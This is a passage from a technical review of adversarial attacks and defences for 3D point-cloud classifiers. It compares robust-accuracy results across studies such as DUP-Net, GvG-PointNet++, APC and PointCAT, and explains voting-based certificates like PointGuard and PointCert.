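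The upsampler has a gradient, but the deletion step doesn't, because a point either stays or goes. The team held the set of deleted points fixed within each attack step, calculated the gradient for the surviving points, and chose the deleted points again at the next step. The table shows accuracy under several attacks. The team ran C&W as a targeted attack with no fixed budget on 250 objects from ten classes.

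| Attack | PointNet alone (%) | With upsampler (%) | Complete DUP-Net (%) | Average total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 0 |
| C&W against PointNet | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| C&W against PointNet and upsampler | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| C&W against complete DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.62 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | – |

The original DUP-Net evaluation used the attack in the second row, which left 84.5% accuracy. The adaptive version reduced accuracy to 0% but needed about twice the displacement, so DUP-Net made the attack harder. The team still found the resulting clouds almost indistinguishable by eye.

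The last row is worse for DUP-Net, because PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.8% without any special design. PGD moves all points slightly, so few stand out as outliers, and the team found that the upsampler is sensitive to such shifts. The 84.5% figure therefore depended heavily on the choice of attack.

### The failure of GvG-PointNet++

The second defence, GvG-PointNet++, tries to detect which parts of a cloud an attacker has disturbed. The network computes 128 local features and learns to predict the object's centre from each one. If a prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre, the network discards that feature. Training minimises cross-entropy plus an auxiliary loss, the total error of the predicted centres.

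An attack that only raises the cross-entropy gets no gradient through the discarded features. Sun, Koenig and colleagues tried two other attacks. One raises the cross-entropy while keeping the auxiliary loss low, so that the network keeps the disturbed features. The other raises only the auxiliary loss, which makes the network discard features until too few remain for classification.

The table gives accuracy under each attack. The Euclidean budgets are totals for a cloud of 1,024 points.

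| What the attack raises | ε = 0.01 (%) | ε = 0.05 (%) | Euclidean, 4.4 (%) | Euclidean, 17.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.6 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 15.4 |
| Cross-entropy minus weighted auxiliary loss | 20.1 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Auxiliary loss | 17.9 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

At ε = 0.05, the defence's accuracy was already only 5.4%, and attacking the auxiliary loss reduced it to zero. The Euclidean results show the masking more clearly. A Euclidean budget of 17.7 is enough to change every coordinate by 0.32, which could ruin most shapes, yet the ordinary attack still left 15.4% accuracy. Accuracy above zero at such a large budget probably means that the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

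### What this means for adversarial training

The argument for plain adversarial training is that it puts nothing between the points and the classifier that could block the gradient, so PGD attacks the network actually in use. The failure of two other defences does not show that adversarial training works.

The evidence suggests that adversarial training did not hide PointNet's gradients. Two iterative white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained max-pooling version to 24.3% and 23.5%, while three black-box attacks with about 2,000 queries per object left it between 53.4% and 69.2%. If the gradients had been hidden, the black-box attacks would probably have done better. But the test was not very demanding, because two of the black-box attacks used 32 samples for each gradient estimate, which allows only about 60 estimates per object.

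The gradient-free attacks in the *PointDP* experiments showed that the argument fails for DGCNN and PCT. Adversarial training doesn't remove gradient obfuscation that the network already has. Sun, Nie and colleagues describe the result as the first demonstration that standard adversarial training suffers from gradient obfuscation on point clouds.

### A network that keeps learning during testing

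Adaptive testing becomes harder when a defence changes while in use. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed purified self-training. The first of its two parts is purification, in which another method rebuilds every incoming cloud before classification. They mostly used PointDP's purifier, a diffusion model trained to turn noise into realistic shapes.

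The second part updates the classifier during testing. The classifier labels each incoming cloud and trains on that label if its confidence exceeds its average over the last 512 clouds, so the threshold falls when a new kind of attack lowers its confidence. The method also corrects for classes that the classifier predicts too often, and another loss keeps the distribution of features close to that of clean training clouds. Without this loss, the classifier could reinforce its own mistakes.

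The team mixed clean and attacked clouds in equal numbers and tried eight adaptive attacks that took the purifier into account. The table shows accuracy with purification alone, then with self-training added. The attacked columns give accuracy under the strongest of the eight attacks, which targets the purifier's compressed description of the cloud, with ε = 0.05.

| Network | ModelNet40, clean (%) | ModelNet40, attacked (%) | ScanObjectNN, clean (%) | ScanObjectNN, attacked (%) |
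|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 80.4 → 84.4 | 49.7 → 63.6 | 45.0 → 58.0 | 22.9 → 37.9 |
| PointNet++ | 78.0 → 82.4 | 38.9 → 64.2 | 47.4 → 56.0 | 16.5 → 39.2 |
| PCT | 81.2 → 83.8 | 50.3 → 59.8 | 47.5 → 53.5 | 22.9 → 39.1 |

Self-training raised both clean and robust accuracy in every case, but the complete method still loses a lot of clean accuracy. The team used the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, on which an ordinary PointNet++ has a published accuracy of 77.9%, about 22 points higher than the complete method's. On ModelNet40 the gap is about 8 points. Most of the loss comes from the purifier, because the classifier never trained on rebuilt clouds. One of the team's aims was to avoid retraining the classifier.

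The ablation supports this explanation. In a stream where four fifths of the clouds were attacked, PointNet++ with self-training but no purifier had 89.3% clean accuracy, the same as the undefended network, and averaged 40.7% under four ordinary white-box attacks. The complete method averaged 82.9% under those attacks, but its clean accuracy was 75.0%.

The adaptive attacks tested only half of the defence. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the classifier's original weights but not the updated ones, and generated the attacks in advance against the frozen network. An attacker who followed the updates could attack the current weights, or submit clouds chosen to teach the network wrong labels. As a check, the team ran two gradient-free attacks on 512 objects, and self-training still did better than purification alone. This is some evidence that the gain is real, but it doesn't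 replace an attack on the updating process.

### Why PGD leaves 37.9% in one study and 85.8% in another

PointNet with plain adversarial training correctly classified 37.9% of PGD-attacked ModelNet40 clouds in the 2021 study by Sun, Cao and colleagues, and 85.8% in the 2026 *APC* study. The table compares the main tests in these and other studies. "Per coordinate" means an L∞ limit, and "total" means a Euclidean limit for the whole cloud.

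| Study | Target of the attacks | Limit and steps | Main measure | PointNet with plain AT, under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Koenig and colleagues | defended network (white-box, adaptive for DUP-Net and GvG); also black-box | 0.05 per coordinate, 200 steps | robust accuracy | 16.1 |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | defended network (white-box); also transfer | 0.05 per coordinate, 200 steps | robust accuracy | 37.9 |
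| Huang and colleagues (PointCAT) | defended network (white-box); also transfer | untargeted: 1.1 total, 10 steps; targeted: 4.4 total, 50 steps | attack success | about 17 |
| *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* | separate PointNet (transfer) | up to 0.16 per coordinate | robust accuracy | – |
| Lin and colleagues | purifier and original weights (white-box and adaptive) | 0.05 per coordinate or 1.25 total, 200 steps | robust accuracy | – |
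| *Beyond Defenses* | white-box; also transfer | L∞ limit of unstated size, 20 steps | robust accuracy | 21.6 |
| *APC* | described as white-box, but probably the undefended network | no limits or steps in the main text | robust accuracy | 85.8 |

*APC* doesn't say in the main text whether the attacks were recomputed for each retrained network, but the PGD results give some indication.

One clue is that the attack was fairly weak. It left the undefended PointNet with 11.7% accuracy, compared with 0.3% in the 2021 study. Sun, Koenig and colleagues got a similar 7.1% with PGD at ε = 0.01.

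But a small budget alone probably can't explain the 85.8%. In the 2021 study, a recomputed attack at ε = 0.02 lowered the adversarially trained PointNet's accuracy from 87.7% to 63.2%. If accuracy falls roughly evenly as ε grows, an attack at ε = 0.01 would lower it by about 12 points. In the 2026 study, PGD lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The 12-point estimate is only a rough guide to the 2026 result, because the two studies trained their networks differently and the 2026 attack may have used another kind of limit.

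The result would be much easier to explain if the attacks had been computed in advance on the undefended network. Perturbations computed for one network can act much like random noise on another, and Sun, Cao and colleagues found that random noise hardly lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. DUP-Net's results also suggest this explanation, since it kept 84.5% accuracy under PGD in the 2026 study but only 0.8% under the 200-step PGD of Sun, Koenig and colleagues.

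The 85.8% is therefore best read as accuracy against attacks prepared for another network, and the 37.9% as an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who knows the defended network. The *APC* code is public, so a simple check would be to run 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.05 directly against its adversarially trained PointNet.

### Differences among the white-box results

The 16.1% and 37.9% figures come from the same kind of attack, so the gap between them reflects differences in training, probably including the random rotations in the 2020 study. The PointCAT figure was also measured under a different budget.

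The step-size formula of Huang and colleagues suggests that their Euclidean thresholds refer to the typical change per coordinate. If so, the training threshold of 0.04 allows a total change of 0.04 × √3,072, or about 2.2, and the test thresholds of 0.02 and 0.08 allow about 1.1 and 4.4. This reading is fairly safe because the tests of GvG-PointNet++ explicitly used the same conversion, and all six people who developed that defence also worked on PointCAT.

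An attack that changes every coordinate by 0.05 has a total Euclidean displacement of 2.77. PointCAT's untargeted limit of 1.1 is only 40% of that, yet PGD succeeded 82.6% of the time against PointNet with plain adversarial training, which leaves an accuracy of about 17%. One likely reason is that an attack with a Euclidean limit can concentrate its displacement on fewer points. A total of 1.1 is enough to move 30 points by 0.2 each, much farther than ε = 0.05 allows. Euclidean limits also vary widely between studies. PointCAT's targeted limit of 4.4 is almost 90 times the 0.05 that *Beyond Defenses* used for training, if the 0.05 also applies to the whole cloud.

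Even two attacks in the same study may not be comparable. In the PointCAT tests, Auto Attack succeeded 65.2% of the time against PointNet with plain adversarial training. Ordinary PGD succeeded more often, although Auto Attack is normally stronger. PointCAT ran Auto Attack with its default settings, which probably gave it a smaller budget than PGD.

Some newer attacks have no fixed budget. In *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gradually alter a cloud with a diffusion model guided by a compressed description of an object from another class. A distance penalty keeps the result close to the original. The attack needs no access to the target's parameters and succeeded about 90% of the time. That rate is a poor guide to robust accuracy at ε = 0.05, and the attack isn't adaptive, because it doesn't exploit knowledge of a particular defence.

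### Certificates based on voting

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the network's prediction for a given point cloud. Certified accuracy, the share of test objects whose prediction is both correct and certified, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

*PointGuard* (2021) certifies predictions against attackers who can change a limited number of points but move them any distance. It draws many random subsamples from the cloud, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes only a few points, most small subsamples contain none of them, so most votes stay the same.

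For an attacker who moves r of a cloud's n points, the chance that a random subsample of k points avoids all of the moved ones is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The attack can affect at most a share 1 − q of the votes. In the worst case, all of these go from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − q)

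where p₁ and p₂ are the two classes' original vote shares. With n = 2,048 and k = 16, ten moved points give q = 92.4%, and the leading class needs a lead of just over 15 percentage points. For 50 moved points it needs about 66. Beyond 86, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

Larger subsamples weaken the guarantee. With k = 128, it can cover at most ten moved points. Smaller subsamples tend to lower clean accuracy, since one of 16 points contains less than 1% of the cloud and may not show what the object is. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends on k, much as it depends on ε in adversarial training. Training the classifier on subsamples improved robustness significantly in the *PointGuard* experiments. Each prediction takes many runs of the classifier. Because the program estimates the vote shares from a finite number of subsamples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than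 certainty.

*PointCert* (2023) removes this uncertainty by using a hash function to divide the cloud into separate groups and counting the class predicted for each group as one vote. Adding or deleting a point changes one group, and moving a point changes at most two. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so moving 50 points cannot change the prediction if the leading class is more than 200 votes ahead.

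On ModelNet40, *PointCert* reached a certified accuracy of 79% against an attacker who can change up to 50 points, so its clean accuracy must be at least 79%. PointGuard's certified accuracy was zero in the same comparison. That result must depend on the settings, because the formula above can certify a prediction against 50 moved points when the subsamples are small and the lead is large.

### What certificates do not cover

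These certificates do not cover PGD with an L∞ limit, the main attack in adversarial training research. PGD moves nearly every point a little, while PointGuard and PointCert cover movements of any size but only for a few points. Sun, Cao and colleagues made the same objection to the certified methods available in 2021. CAP's certificate does not cover this attack either, because it only estimates the risk from random perturbations.

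Randomised smoothing, another voting method, guarantees predictions against a limited total displacement instead. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a cloud and certifies the most common prediction for every perturbation below a certain Euclidean radius. If each point can move by at most λ, a radius of δ covers δ²/λ² moved points, rounded down. When points can move anywhere within a ball of radius 1, λ is 2, and covering 50 points requires a radius of about 14.1. In *PointCert*'s comparison, smoothing certified no objects at 50 points.

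Smoothing is also impractical for the usual L∞ budget. To cover every perturbation with ε = 0.05, the certified radius must be at least 2.77. In the standard proof for two classes, the radius is the noise's standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on the vote. If the leading class gets 99.9% of the votes, that factor is 3.09, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.9. In a cloud whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, that much noise would destroy nearly all the shape.
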